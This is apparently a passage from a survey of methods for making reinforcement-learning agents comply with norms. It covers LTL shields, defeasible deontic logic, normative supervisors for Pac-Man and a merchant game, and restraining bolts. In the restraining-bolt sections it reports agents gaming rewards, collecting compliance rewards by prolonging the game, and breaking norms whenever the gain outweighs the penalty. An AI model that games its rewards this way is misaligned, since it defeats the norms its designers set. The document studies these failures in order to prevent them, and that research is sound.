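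An attentive reader can serve as the oracle for a statute with three sections, but Hashmi's thesis, which Governatori supervised, shows that labelling by hand quickly becomes impractical. For a real business process of about 40 tasks, an expert would have had to label more than 25,000 states while considering over 100 obligations. Neufeld and colleagues later automated the labelling with an algorithm that uses a defeasible deontic logic as its oracle.

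*No Time for Compliance* (Governatori and Hashmi, 2015) directs the criticism at business compliance tools based on temporal logic. Hashmi's thesis examines one of them, COMPAS, which lets users choose ready-made patterns and translates them into LTL. Its pattern for compensation is defective when the original norm is a prohibition, because the resulting formula requires both that *A* never happen and that it happen, so no run can satisfy it.

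The rest of Hashmi's case against COMPAS is weaker. COMPAS has no pattern for permission, so Hashmi supplies one by treating permission as F again. With that addition, the tool approves a process that collects personal information, collects medical information and then destroys the personal information, all without a court order. Alechina and colleagues' formula for violating runs would have rejected the process at the second task. The example does show that a user who adds permissions in the obvious way can get a violating process approved.

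### Why no LTL operator can mean "obligatory"

Neufeld and colleagues prove that no temporal operator, not just G, can stand for obligation. Their proof assumes only that some run complies with at least one obligation.

Take the rule that a robot must knock when a door is closed. Suppose LTL had an operator Ob such that Ob(*knock*, *closed*) meant "knocking is obligatory when the door is closed" and was true of exactly the runs that comply with this rule. The proof derives a contradiction in four steps:

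1. Choose a run in which the robot knocks at every closed door. It complies with the rule, so Ob(*knock*, *closed*) is true of it.
2. The negation, ¬Ob(*knock*, *closed*), must mean that knocking is not obligatory when the door is closed. In other words, the robot may leave out the knock.
3. That is a permission, and no run can violate a permission. The chosen run therefore complies with it, so ¬Ob(*knock*, *closed*) is also true of that run.
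4. A formula and its negation are now both true of the same run, which is impossible.

The proof works because negation affects truth and compliance differently. If a formula is true of a run, its negation is false of that run. But a robot that always knocks complies with "you must knock", and would also comply with "you need not knock" if that were the rule instead, even though the two rules cannot be in force together. The argument does not depend on time, so adding more temporal operators to LTL would not help.

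The argument depends on step 2, which requires the negated formula to express the absence of an obligation. Engineers can drop that requirement if they only need to tell compliant runs from non-compliant ones. They can then use a compliance specification, an LTL formula that is true of exactly those runs that violate no norm in a given set. For a single obligation to do *p* when *q* is true, the compliance specification is G (*q* → *p*), or G (*closed* → *knock*) for the robot. Its negation, F (*closed* ∧ ¬*knock*), means that the robot at some point fails to knock at a closed door, which is a violation rather than a permission.

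A compliance specification has no separate way to state exceptions, so its author must write them into the conditions. If the robot must knock except in an emergency, the formula becomes G ((*closed* ∧ ¬*emergency*) → *knock*). Neufeld and colleagues consider this tedious but possible. They also warn that LTL cannot describe every set of runs, so some sets of norms may have no compliance specification.

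### Full and weak compliance

Contrary-to-duty obligations complicate specification because they require two notions of compliance. Neufeld and colleagues call a run fully compliant if it violates no obligation, and weakly compliant if, for every obligation it violates, it fulfils another that the violation brought into force. Under this definition, every fully compliant run is also weakly compliant, whereas Alechina and colleagues keep the two classes separate.

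Under full compliance, the duty to make amends does not change which runs are compliant, because it applies only to runs that break the ban, and those runs already fail.

Under weak compliance, the original ban usually has no effect. If the rules on personal information were the only ones, a firm could collect as much as it liked, provided it destroyed everything unread. The full privacy act is an exception because its ban on medical information depends on whether the ban on personal information is in force.

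Weak compliance is a reasonable standard for the privacy act because the act excuses firms that make amends. Neufeld and colleagues point out that it is a terrible standard for Forrester's gentle murder, where any number of killings would comply as long as they were gentle. The two cases have much the same logical form, and only someone who understands the norms can tell whether the secondary duty makes up for the violation or merely limits the damage.

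### Norms that a shield cannot enforce

Suppose an engineer accepts weak compliance and wants a shield to keep a software agent within the privacy act. The agent may produce any run that is not violating, and a formula with two parts describes those runs:

G (¬*C* → ¬*D*) ∧ G ((¬*C* ∧ *A*) → F *B*)

The part about medical information is a safety property, because the violation is visible as soon as the agent collects the data without an order. The part about personal information is a liveness property, because an agent that has kept illegal data for ten years could still destroy them. The violation never becomes certain at any step, so a standard shield has no action to block. Such a shield therefore cannot enforce every norm that LTL can express.

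F *B* is not a safety property under Alpern and Schneider's definition, but Neufeld and colleagues describe the "safety fragment" of LTL as the formulas that use X, G and F but not U. Their description can mislead readers into thinking that the whole formula above is safe to hand to a shield.

Alechina and colleagues suggest in a footnote that *B* would be better written as ¬*read* U *destroyed*, meaning that nobody reads the data before they are destroyed. A shield can then enforce part of the duty by blocking every attempt to read the data, but it still cannot guarantee that the agent ever destroys them.

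Newer shields can also enforce liveness properties. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak et al., 2025) presents one for a class of requirements that includes everything expressible in LTL. It requires information about which states can follow which, but not how likely each transition is. The shield gradually shifts the agent's choices towards actions that make progress on the liveness requirement, and an adjustable parameter controls how strongly. In a simulated factory, a robot that would otherwise only collect rewards visits a required area more often when the parameter is higher. Such a shield could make the agent destroy the data eventually, but "eventually" still sets no date by which an inspector could expect the data to be gone.

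According to the same footnote, a real law would set a time limit, such as the next state. The requirement then becomes G ((¬*C* ∧ *A*) → X *B*), which is a safety property. Alechina, Logan and Dastani show more generally that whether a state violates a norm with a deadline depends only on the part of the run up to that state, which makes such norms candidates for runtime enforcement. However, if the agent can always destroy the data in time, a shield for this formula would let it collect personal information without a court order and then force it to destroy the information at the next step.

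## Translating a system of norms into safety specifications

The algorithm by Neufeld and colleagues automates deciding which runs comply with a set of norms. Someone still has to write down the norms, but can do so one at a time, in a logic designed for norms. A theorem prover for that logic finds the situations that break a norm, and the algorithm then writes a specification forbidding them in LTL, the form a shield needs.

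### Defeasible deontic logic

A theory in defeasible deontic logic consists of facts, rules and a ranking of the rules. The facts describe the current situation. The rules come in three kinds:

- A strict rule has no exceptions. If a robot has opened a resident's medical file, it has accessed health data.
- A defeasible rule holds unless something overrides it. If it is night, the robot must stay out of the bedrooms.
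- A defeater blocks a conclusion without supporting another one. If a resident has called the robot, it no longer follows that the robot must stay out, but it doesn't follow that the robot must go in.

The ranking settles conflicts between rules. Suppose another rule requires the robot to check every bedroom when the fire alarm rings. If this rule outranks the night rule, the robot has a duty to go in during a fire. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) describes a park where one rule forbids vehicles to enter and another requires them to enter in an emergency. Without a ranking, the logic derives neither the ban nor the duty in an emergency, so a driver has weak permission both to enter and to stay out.

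Another of their examples shows why permissions need their own kind of rule. Drivers must not make U-turns at traffic lights unless a sign allows it. If an engineer writes the sign's effect as a duty that outranks the ban, every driver who reaches the sign has to make a U-turn. A defeater removes the ban without adding a duty, which is how a strong permission should work.

To derive a conclusion, the prover needs a rule that supports it and whose conditions hold. It also searches for rules that support the opposite conclusion, and for each one it must show either that the rule's conditions fail or that a stronger rule defeats it. A violation exists when the prover can derive that *p* is obligatory but cannot derive *p* itself. The time needed to draw all conclusions grows linearly with the size of the theory. Neufeld reports that SPINdle, the prover used in this work, can handle thousands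 of rules in under three seconds.

### Finding the bad states

The first algorithm takes the norms and the list of labels that can be true or false in the agent's states. It then works as follows:

1. Take one combination of labels. Treat the labels in it as true and all the others as false.
2. Have the prover derive every obligation that is in force in that situation.
3. If the prover cannot derive that each of these obligations is fulfilled, add the combination to a list of bad states.
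4. Repeat for every possible combination of labels.
5. For each bad state, write an LTL formula that says "never in this state", and join all these formulas with "and".

Neufeld's thesis works through a small example. One norm requires saving electricity when a room is empty, and a constitutive norm says that having the lights off counts as saving electricity. The two labels, *on* and *empty*, give four combinations:

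| Lights | Room | Obligation in force | Fulfilled? | Bad state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Occupied | None | – | No |
| Off | Empty | Save electricity | Yes | No |
| On | Occupied | None | – | No |
| On | Empty | Save electricity | No | Yes |

The output is G ¬(*on* ∧ *empty*). It contains no obligation and no mention of saving electricity, because the prover has already taken both into account. It also omits exceptions and priorities, because the prover resolves any conflicts between rules in a given state first. The algorithm then records only whether the state is acceptable.

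Neufeld and colleagues offer a proof that the output is a compliance specification for the norms. The theorem assumes that the norms mention only labels, or terms that constitutive norms define from labels. The printed formula contains a mistake, which the thesis repeats. It lists the labels that are present in a bad state but omits those that are absent. Suppose a robot may move only when the corridor is lit. The bad state is *moving* without *lit*, but the printed formula gives G ¬*moving*, which forbids the robot from ever moving. Adding the absent labels as negations gives G ¬(*moving* ∧ ¬*lit*), and the theorem then holds.

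### Norms about actions

Labels describe states, but many norms concern an agent's actions. Neufeld shows that the first algorithm can therefore enforce a norm too strictly or fail to enforce it at all. For example, when a driver must stop at a red light, the prover can never derive that the driver has stopped, because stopping is an action rather than a label. The algorithm therefore lists every state with a red light as bad, and the car must never come to one. A ban on drinking while driving has no effect, because no label records the act of drinking and the algorithm finds no bad state.

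A second algorithm gets around this by describing each action through its visible effect, meaning a condition that holds before the action and another that holds after it. Stopping takes the car from *driving* to ¬*driving*, and drinking takes the driver from *sober* to ¬*sober*. The algorithm goes through all the label combinations again and adds one action at a time to the facts. If an action fulfils every obligation in a state that was on the bad list, the state comes off the list and the action becomes mandatory there. If an action breaks an obligation in a state that was not on the list, the action becomes prohibited there. The two driving norms then produce these formulas:

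- G (*red_light* → (*driving* ∧ X ¬*driving*)): at a red light, the car is driving now and not driving at the next step.
- G (*driving* → ¬(*sober* ∧ X ¬*sober*)): while driving, the driver does not go from sober to not sober.

The first formula is too strict because a car waiting at a red light violates it by not driving. Moving *driving* into the condition gives G ((*red_light* ∧ *driving*) → X ¬*driving*), which solves this. The published pseudocode also records at most one mandatory action for each state. If either of two actions would fulfil the obligation, the algorithm makes the first one it tries compulsory, and the formula can rule out the other.

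Some actions have no reliable visible effect. In another of Neufeld's examples, a driver must sound the horn when an oncoming car swerves into the lane. An engineer might describe sounding the horn as a change from *swerve* to ¬*swerve*. But the other driver may ignore the horn, so that a driver who sounded it seems to have broken the rule, or may correct course unprompted, so that a driver who did nothing seems to have complied. The translation is reliable only if no two actions share the same before and after conditions, and if each action's conditions fit all its possible outcomes.

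The formulas from both algorithms use only G and X, and any violation shows up within two consecutive states, so the formulas are safety properties in the standard sense. Neufeld and colleagues define their "safety fragment" of LTL to admit F as well. The algorithms avoid F by treating every obligation as a maintenance obligation, and they cannot accept achievement obligations, such as the duty to destroy data.

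### The cost of trying every combination

The number of combinations doubles with each added label. Ten labels give 1,024 combinations, and twenty give about a million. The game that Neufeld and colleagues use as a test has 29 labels, so the algorithm would have to check 2²⁹, or about 537 million, combinations if it tried them all.

Each combination needs its own run of the prover. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, measured 16.6 milliseconds per verdict for a small set of rules in the same logic. At that speed, 537 million verdicts would take about 103 days, and the second algorithm would have to repeat this for each action. The actual time depends on the prover, the rules and the computer, but each new label doubles the work, so doubling the computer's speed offsets only one more label.

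Neufeld suggests leaving out labels that the norms never mention. This helps a great deal in the test game, where one set of norms mentions only three labels and so needs only eight combinations. It would help less with a large body of law, which mentions many circumstances. The algorithms run only once, before training, so they add no computation while the agent acts. But if anyone changes a norm, the engineers have to run them again and then rebuild the shield or retrain the agent.

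### The environmentally friendly merchant

In the test game, a merchant crosses a forest from home to a market. The forest is divided into cells, some with trees or rocks. The merchant can cut wood from trees and ore from rocks, pick up what it has cut, and sell it at the market. It gets rewards for cutting, picking up and delivering. Bandits attack in some cells, and the merchant can then fight them, hand over its goods or try to escape. Escape always fails in the version used. The merchant is not allowed to step back into the cell it has just left.

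Neufeld and colleagues picked the best paths by hand from those that satisfied each formula, because the shielding tool they had in mind, TEMPEST, was still under development. They did not train a merchant under the formulas, so the study shows which behaviour the formulas permit but not whether a learning agent with a shield would find it.

Their first set of norms has a general duty, two definitions and an exception:

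- The merchant must be environmentally friendly.
- Deforestation counts as not being environmentally friendly.
- Picking up wood counts as deforestation.
- The merchant may pick up wood if it is not carrying any.

The algorithms turn all this into one formula, in which *at_collected* is true just after the merchant has picked something up:

G ((*at_wood* ∧ *has_wood*) → ¬(*at_wood* ∧ X *at_collected*))

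Under this formula, a merchant that already has wood must not pick up more. On the best path that satisfies it, the merchant brings exactly one piece of wood to market, as intended. But it also cuts down other trees and leaves the wood on the ground, because cutting earns a small reward and only picking up wood counts as deforestation. The translation reproduces this gap in the norms.

A second version closes the gap by making cutting down a tree count as deforestation too. It also says that whenever the merchant may pick up wood, it may cut a tree. One permission now depends on another, as in the privacy act that defeated Governatori's formulas. Here the dependence causes no trouble, because the prover works out who has permission before anything is written in LTL. The output contains the old formula and a similar one for cutting:

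G ((*at_tree* ∧ *has_wood*) → ¬(*at_tree* ∧ X *at_wood*))

The best path now cuts and collects from one tree and leaves the others standing. But the new formula forbids more than the norms do. It treats any move from a state with a tree to a state with loose wood as cutting. If loose wood lay in a cell next to a tree, a merchant walking from the tree to the wood would produce the same labels. The formula would then forbid a merchant with wood from taking that harmless step. The map in the study has no such cell, so the path is still correct.

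An engineer could repair this by adding a label that records the last action, but this would enlarge the state space, and each added label would double the number of combinations to check. Neufeld points out another problem that the repair would not fix. The formulas never mention deforestation or the environment, so someone who wants to know why the merchant refused to cut a tree has to go back to the original norms.

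### The pacifist merchant

The second set of norms in the study contains a contrary-to-duty obligation:

- The merchant must stay out of dangerous areas.
- If it is in a dangerous area, it must negotiate.
- Handing over its goods counts as negotiating.

On the map used, the merchant must pass through one dangerous area to leave the area around its home. Later it reaches a second dangerous area, which it can avoid, although the route through it is more rewarding. A sensible merchant would enter the first area because it has to, hand over its goods there, and avoid the second.

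Under full compliance, which allows no violation, the algorithms produce several formulas that together amount to G ¬*at_danger*. The merchant then satisfies every norm but cannot leave the area around its home, so it never reaches the market.

Neufeld and colleagues then tried weak compliance, under which negotiating makes up for entering danger. To get a formula for this, they deleted the ban on dangerous areas and ran the algorithms again:

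G (*at_danger* → (¬*empty* ∧ X *empty*))

Here *empty* means that the merchant is carrying nothing, so the formula requires a merchant in danger to go from having goods to having none. It gives the merchant no reason to avoid danger. The best path under this formula goes through both dangerous areas, although the merchant could have avoided one of them.

The formula may also have the same defect as the red-light formula. If *at_danger* stays true while the merchant is still in the cell after paying, the formula is false at the next step because the merchant has nothing left to hand over. The thesis gives a version of the norm that applies only while the merchant is under attack, which would avoid this problem. A working shield would have revealed such a defect immediately, whereas someone choosing paths by hand could easily miss it.

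Neufeld's normative supervisor, which consults the prover at every step, did produce the sensible route.

### Why neither kind of compliance works

With the privacy act, each kind of compliance seemed to make one of the two norms redundant. Neufeld and colleagues prove that this holds in general with two propositions that explain the pacifist merchant's failures.

Proposition 1 states that, under full compliance, deleting the contrary-to-duty obligation (here, the duty to negotiate) makes no difference to which runs comply.

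Under weak compliance, deleting the primary obligation (here, the ban on dangerous areas) makes no difference (Proposition 2), so Neufeld and colleagues could delete the ban to get their second formula. The proposition requires that no other norm depend on the ban being in force, and that no further duty apply when the merchant fails to negotiate.

The sensible merchant needs both norms:

| What the merchant does | Full compliance | Weak compliance | What the norms intend |
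|---|---|---|---|
| Never enters danger | Compliant | Compliant | Best |
| Enters an area it can't avoid and hands over its goods | Violation | Compliant | Acceptable |
| Enters an area it could have avoided and hands over its goods | Violation | Compliant | Wrong |
| Enters and fights | Violation | Violation | Worst |

A formula sorts runs into only two groups, which is too few for norms that rank them in at least three. The difference between the two middle rows also depends on whether the merchant could have taken another route. The merchant's own run doesn't record this, so the map is needed to determine which other runs were possible.

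LTL can still describe the right route on a particular map. If each dangerous area has its own label, an engineer can write a formula that bans the avoidable area and requires payment in the unavoidable one. But the engineer then has to decide which danger is unavoidable on every new map, which is the kind of judgement the algorithm was supposed to take over.

Neufeld calls a contrary-to-duty obligation compensatory if it works like the one in the privacy act, and sub-ideal if it works like the one in Forrester's gentle murder. The merchant's duty to negotiate could be either. If giving goods to the bandits is a toll, the weak formula is correct and the merchant may pass through danger as often as it can pay. The formula fails only if entering danger is wrong even when the merchant pays.

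### Keeping the ranking

Defeasible deontic logic can record that one way of complying is better than another. Governatori and colleagues use the operator ⊗ for this. In their example, a customer with an invoice must pay within seven days ⊗ pay with 5% interest ⊗ pay with 10% interest. Each duty comes into force when the customer fails to fulfil the one before it. A customer who ends up paying the 10% has complied with the contract, though to a lower degree than one who paid on time. If a lawyer writes the same terms as three separate rules, that customer has broken two of them. The operator lets the norms' writer mark a duty as compensatory. A translation to LTL would lose the degree of compliance, because an LTL formula is either true or false.

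Another target language is answer set programming (ASP), in which a solver searches for all the situations consistent with a set of rules. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) writes norms as weak constraints, which the solver may break at a penalty, so it can still find an answer when norms conflict. Each constraint has a priority level, and the solver minimizes the total penalty at the highest level first, then at each lower level in turn.

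In one of Hatschka and colleagues' test cases, a cottage must not have a fence, though a cottage by the sea may have one. If a cottage does have a fence, it must be white. They point out that treating the colour rule as another exception would lose part of the original ban, because it would allow white fences, which are still undesirable. The same mistake occurs under weak compliance in the merchant example. Hatschka and colleagues have used their encoding to filter the actions of an agent playing the video game Pac-Man.

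*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of programming but writes obligations as hard constraints, which exclude every situation in which an obligation is unfulfilled. This brings back the problem in Proposition 1, because if a ban excludes every situation with a violation, a duty that applies after a violation can never apply unless the program first lifts the ban. Their method does let a program include some norms and leave out others.

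Neufeld and colleagues suggest training an agent with several objectives, so that it aims for full compliance and falls back on weak compliance only when full compliance is unlikely.

### From a verdict to a physical limit

The theorem about the first algorithm assumes that the labels are accurate and that they match what the norms mean. Both assumptions hold in a computer game, where the program records exactly which cell the merchant is in. Waldner and colleagues measured what happens when a robot has to work out the facts from camera images.

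Their simulated robot arm pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells. The centre cell is off limits unless a sign turns green, and if the cube ends up there illegally, the arm must move it out. While the arm is working, the system queries a reasoner for defeasible deontic logic and removes the forbidden pushes from the planner's options, rather than compiling the norms into a formula in advance. This avoids going through all the label combinations, because the reasoner evaluates only situations that come up. Each verdict takes 16.6 milliseconds, which is negligible beside the 12.5 seconds the planner needs for each push.

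Reasoning at runtime also preserves both parts of the contrary-to-duty obligation. The planner avoids the centre cell while the cube is outside it and aims for the nearest legal cell once the cube is inside. The researchers tested this by adding a norm partway through each run, which reset the sign and so withdrew any permission to be in the centre. The cube was in the centre at that moment in 152 of 400 runs, and in 114 of those the arm had moved it to a legal cell by the next step. A shield compiled from the old norms would have needed recompiling first.

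With the rules, the arm kept the cube out of forbidden cells in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times as often as with the same planner alone. With perfect knowledge of the cube's position, compliance was 93%, so most of the failures came from errors about where the cube was. Such errors also led to needless orders. The reasoner ordered the cube out of the centre 129 times, and in 68 of those cases the cube was not there. Widening the forbidden zone by 4 centimetres raised compliance to 88.7%. Safety engineers routinely use margins like this, and the method carries over directly here because the norm concerns a position in space. It can't be applied in the same way to a label such as "the resident has consented", because there is no distance to widen.

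Even with perfect perception, someone has to decide what it means for the cube to be in the centre cell. The rule could refer to the cube's midpoint or to any part of it, and could apply throughout a push or only once the cube has come to rest. Waldner and colleagues scored the same 400 runs under each reading. The arm complied in 65.5% of runs if no part of the cube may touch the cell at any time, and in 97.8% if only the midpoint counts, and only at rest. All these readings fit the rule's wording, and its drafters would probably never have thought to choose between them. Waldner and colleagues propose that every rule for robots should come with the measurement its drafters had in mind, so that others can check the engineer's choice.

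## Supervising and training agents that learn

The robot arm in the cube experiment consulted a reasoner before every push. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues had already tried this in 2021 with an agent that plays Pac-Man, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The reasoner can filter the actions of a trained agent, or it can grade actions during training so that the agent learns to comply by itself. A filter checks every action but can't plan ahead, while an agent that has learned from penalties does plan ahead but complies only when compliance brings it more reward.

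### How the supervisor picks an action

In Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze eating food pellets and avoiding two ghosts. Eating a power pellet makes the ghosts "scared" for a while, and the player can then eat them for 200 points each. The researchers added the norm that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. The agent can only stop or move in four directions, so constitutive norms define when a move counts as eating a ghost. For example, moving north counts if the ghost is scared and within one cell of the cell to the north. The rule includes neighbouring cells because the ghost may move at the same moment.

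The normative supervisor then works as follows at every step:

1. It writes down the current positions, and whether the ghosts are scared, as facts in defeasible deontic logic, and adds the norms as rules.
2. The theorem prover derives which actions are obligatory and which are forbidden.
3. The supervisor removes the forbidden actions, and the agent takes the remaining action from which it expects the highest score.
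4. If no action remains, the supervisor looks for the lesser evil. It assumes in turn that each possible action is obligatory, and subtracts the number of norms that this assumption defeats from the number that apply. The agent chooses among the actions with the best result.

The last step counts norms without weighing them, so it treats a grave violation as no worse than a trivial one. It can still handle a contrary-to-duty obligation. The researchers added a rule that if Pac-Man does eat a ghost, he must do so while standing still. They then gave the supervisor a recorded situation in which every action risked eating a ghost, and the only action it recommended was stopping.

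For a larger test, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, took an agent that had learned to hunt ghosts and ran 1,000 games with the supervisor and 1,000 without:

| | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without supervisor | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| With supervisor | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |

The agent ate over 97% fewer ghosts and won about as often. Its score fell by almost 400 points, about 340 of which were points for the ghosts it no longer ate. In the 2021 study, an agent that had learned to hunt ghosts ate none under this norm, but that test covered only 100 games.

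The supervisor fails when the agent has no compliant action left. Neufeld and colleagues prove that this happens only when Pac-Man is in a passage with a scared ghost on each side or in a dead end with a scared ghost coming in. They also found a case that the norms don't cover. If Pac-Man and a ghost enter a power pellet's cell together, the ghost becomes scared and Pac-Man eats it in the same instant. The ghost wasn't scared when the supervisor checked the move, so no norm forbade the move.

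### The costs of checking one step at a time

The prover took 1.1 milliseconds per step on average and 97 milliseconds at worst. Finding a lesser evil took 46 milliseconds on average. These delays are harmless in a game with about 50 rules but could matter for an agent that has to react quickly under a large body of law.

The lack of planning did more harm in one test where the researchers also forbade Pac-Man to enter the cells with power pellets, so that the ghosts would never become scared. Pac-Man doesn't need power pellets to win, yet it won only 13.9% of its games. The agent had learned its policy without this ban and kept choosing the forbidden move. Sometimes its second choice was to stop, so it stood still until the situation changed or a ghost ate it. The ban also created new places where ghosts could trap it.

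*Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) describes a self-driving car that plans a route along a private road it may not use. Its supervisor intervenes only when the car reaches that road. If the street leading there is one-way, the car must either trespass or reverse illegally. A different route would have avoided both violations, but by then the supervisor can only choose which one the car commits.

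### Turning verdicts into penalties

Neufeld's remedy is to use the supervisor's verdicts in training. The agent receives a penalty of −1 for every action that doesn't comply and 0 for every action that does. It learns to estimate each action's future score and future penalties. To choose an action, it keeps only those with the best penalty estimate, then takes the one with the highest expected score. The size of the penalty makes no difference, because the score only breaks ties between equally compliant actions. In experiments, agents trained this way and still supervised afterwards got into fewer situations where a violation was inevitable, and did better at their task.

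However, a yes-or-no verdict can't handle contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when another obligation has been violated. If bandits attack the pacifist merchant in a dangerous area, it should hand over its goods. But anything it does there violates the ban on being in dangerous areas, so fighting and handing over its goods both get −1. The merchant then chooses by score and fights to keep its goods.

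Neufeld therefore replaces the verdict with a count of the norms an action violates. Fighting scores −2 and handing over the goods scores −1, so the merchant hands them over. Counting also lets the agent accept one violation now to avoid several later. Like the lesser-evil score, the count has the weakness that it treats two trivial violations as worse than one grave one.

Training takes many thousands of steps, and calling the prover at each one is slow. Neufeld also describes a "normative filter", a function that replaces the prover in both training and operation. An algorithm builds this function from the norms, and using it makes training much shorter.

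### Restraining bolts

A restraining bolt uses rewards to teach an agent to meet requirements, without a theorem prover. Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the technique for safe reinforcement learning in 2019 and named it after a device in *Star Wars* that keeps droids obedient. The engineer writes each requirement as a formula, in a version of LTL for runs that end, and attaches a reward to it. A program converts the formula into an automaton, a simple machine whose state records what matters about the run so far. The agent observes this state along with its surroundings, so it can learn requirements that depend on the past. The agent receives the reward whenever the run so far satisfies the formula.

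This arrangement can backfire with conditional norms, as Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, showed in 2024. A merchant that must not cut trees is complying at every step it spends away from trees, so it earns the reward for compliance just by prolonging the game. In their example, the merchant gets 50 points for extracting wood or ore and 100 for each item it sells. A reward loses 10% of its value for each step the merchant has to wait for it. Let *r* be the reward for each step of compliance:

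- If the merchant cuts the tree, it gets 50 points at once and 100 more when it sells the wood six steps later. To make it leave the tree alone, *r* must be greater than 50 + 100 × 0.9⁶, or about 103.
- The merchant can also stay in a dangerous area, trying to escape and failing 15 times until the game ends, and collect *r* each time. To make it go to market instead, *r* must be less than about 60.

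No value of *r* meets both conditions.

The three researchers solve this by reversing the scheme. In their "normative restraining bolt", each formula describes a violation, and the agent receives a penalty when the formula becomes true, so it no longer earns anything by waiting around. For an obligation to do *p* when *q* is true, the formula is F (*q* ∧ ¬*p*). The idea comes from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed an obligation as something that necessarily leads to a sanction if it is not fulfilled.

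Two additions make the scheme work for more norms. First, the automaton resets after each violation, so that every new violation carries the same penalty as the first. Without the reset, a merchant that had entered danger once would have no further reason to stay out. Second, a permission carries a reward that cancels the penalty for the act it permits. For example, cutting a tree incurs a penalty of 100 points, but cutting one while carrying no wood also earns 100. With these values, the merchant learned to cut exactly one tree.

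### Why penalties succeed where a hard constraint fails

Translating the merchant's two norms into a single formula made one of them redundant. The restraining bolt instead gives each norm its own penalty. Neufeld and colleagues set 5 points for being in a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over the goods during an attack. For one step under attack, this gives:

| What the merchant does | Hard constraint | Total penalty |
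|---|---|---|
| Stays out of danger | Compliant | 0 |
| Enters and hands over its goods | Violation | 5 |
| Enters and fights | Violation | 125 |

The merchant has to cross the first dangerous area, so a shield enforcing the hard constraint would leave it no permitted action there. With penalties, it crosses and hands over its goods, because this incurs a penalty of 5 rather than 125. It can avoid the second dangerous area and does so, even though the route through that area has more resources. Entering would force the merchant to give up its goods or incur another 120, in addition to the penalty of 5, which looks too low to deter it alone.

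This flexibility means giving up a shield's guarantee that, if its model is accurate, the agent will never violate its specification. An agent with a restraining bolt will violate a norm whenever it expects to gain more than the penalty. It also has to commit violations during training to learn the penalties, which may be acceptable in a simulator but not in a nursing home. The researchers found the penalties of 5 and 120 by trial and error, so someone who changes the merchant's rewards may have to search for new ones.

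### Computing the penalties, or searching for them

A 2025 successor, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan), recovers part of the guarantee. It uses multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), which treats each norm as a separate goal. The engineer only ranks the norms, and an algorithm calculates the penalties. The algorithm first finds the policies that are best under some choice of penalties, then picks the one that fits the ranking and calculates the smallest penalties that make it the best policy.

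The researchers prove that every optimal policy under these penalties minimises the expected number of violations of the top-ranked norm. Among the policies that achieve this minimum, an optimal policy also minimises expected violations of the second norm, and so on down the ranking. Violations further in the future count for less. The minimum may not be zero, and the theorem applies only to an agent that has learned an optimal policy.

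For the merchant's two norms, the algorithm found that penalties of 2.9 and 67.7 are enough. In another test, the merchant's first duty was to reach the market before sunset and its second was to avoid danger. The penalties were 15.5 for arriving late and 57.5 for entering danger. The more important norm had the smaller penalty because the merchant already earns points at the market and needs little extra pressure to go there. A penalty only has to outweigh what the agent would gain from the violation, so its size is a poor measure of how serious the violation is.

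The calculation for that test, which involved a small map and two norms, took about two and a half hours and used up to 256 gigabytes of memory. It would be infeasible for Pac-Man. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) therefore search for penalties instead of calculating them. Their agents use neural networks, which can handle far more states than the tables in the earlier work. For each set of norms, the researchers tried 100 combinations of penalties and trained five agents with each. Training one agent can take around five hours on a single processor core, so a set of norms may need as much as 2,500 hours of processor time.

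The agents violated simple norms very rarely. Without norms, they ate about 3.7 ghosts per game, and with a ban on eating ghosts they ate fewer than 0.01. A harder test combined the ban with a higher-ranked duty to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100. The better of two learning algorithms missed this deadline in 3.6% of games and ate 1.03 ghosts per game, close to the one the duty requires. The other algorithm missed the deadline in 41% of games and won only 18%. When agents also had to stop for a turn after eating a ghost, the better algorithm ate 1.1 ghosts per game and failed to stop only about three times in 1,000 games.

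In the 2026 study, Neufeld and colleagues also drop the strict ranking, because it can stop an agent from doing anything useful. If a self-driving car's top-ranked norm were to avoid collisions, a car that followed the ranking strictly would never drive, since every trip carries some risk of a collision. They instead judge each combination of penalties by a formula that gives higher-ranked norms more weight, but lets a large improvement on a lower-ranked norm make up for a slight loss on a higher-ranked one. This produces more sensible behaviour, but the 2025 theorem no longer covers it.

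### Keeping norms apart from reward

Some researchers prefer not to convert norms into rewards. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) describes a home-care robot that earns reward for finishing three jobs quickly: giving a medication reminder, helping with the shower and making breakfast. People expect the shower to come before breakfast on most days, and the medication to come after breakfast except on fasting days. The robot is also allowed to let the person linger over coffee. Makarova and Abbas argue that it is very difficult to design a reward that balances all this correctly.

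In Makarova and Abbas's method, the reward represents only the robot's task. The norms are a separate constraint, written in a deontic logic whose formulas can include probabilities. An obligation might require, for example, that the robot reach its goal and avoid a pit with probability at least 0.5. The algorithm improves an initial policy step by step, checking the constraint each time. Makarova and Abbas prove that it reaches a local optimum, meaning a policy that small changes can't improve, though a very different policy might also satisfy the constraint and receive more reward.

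A probability threshold allows the car to leave the garage, because the engineer can require only that the risk of collision stay below some small number. Someone has to justify that number, and Makarova and Abbas suggest that engineers can often derive it from component failure rates. The method doesn't yet handle conflicts between norms. It also doesn't rank policies that fail the constraint, so when no policy can satisfy the constraint, the method can't identify the least bad one.

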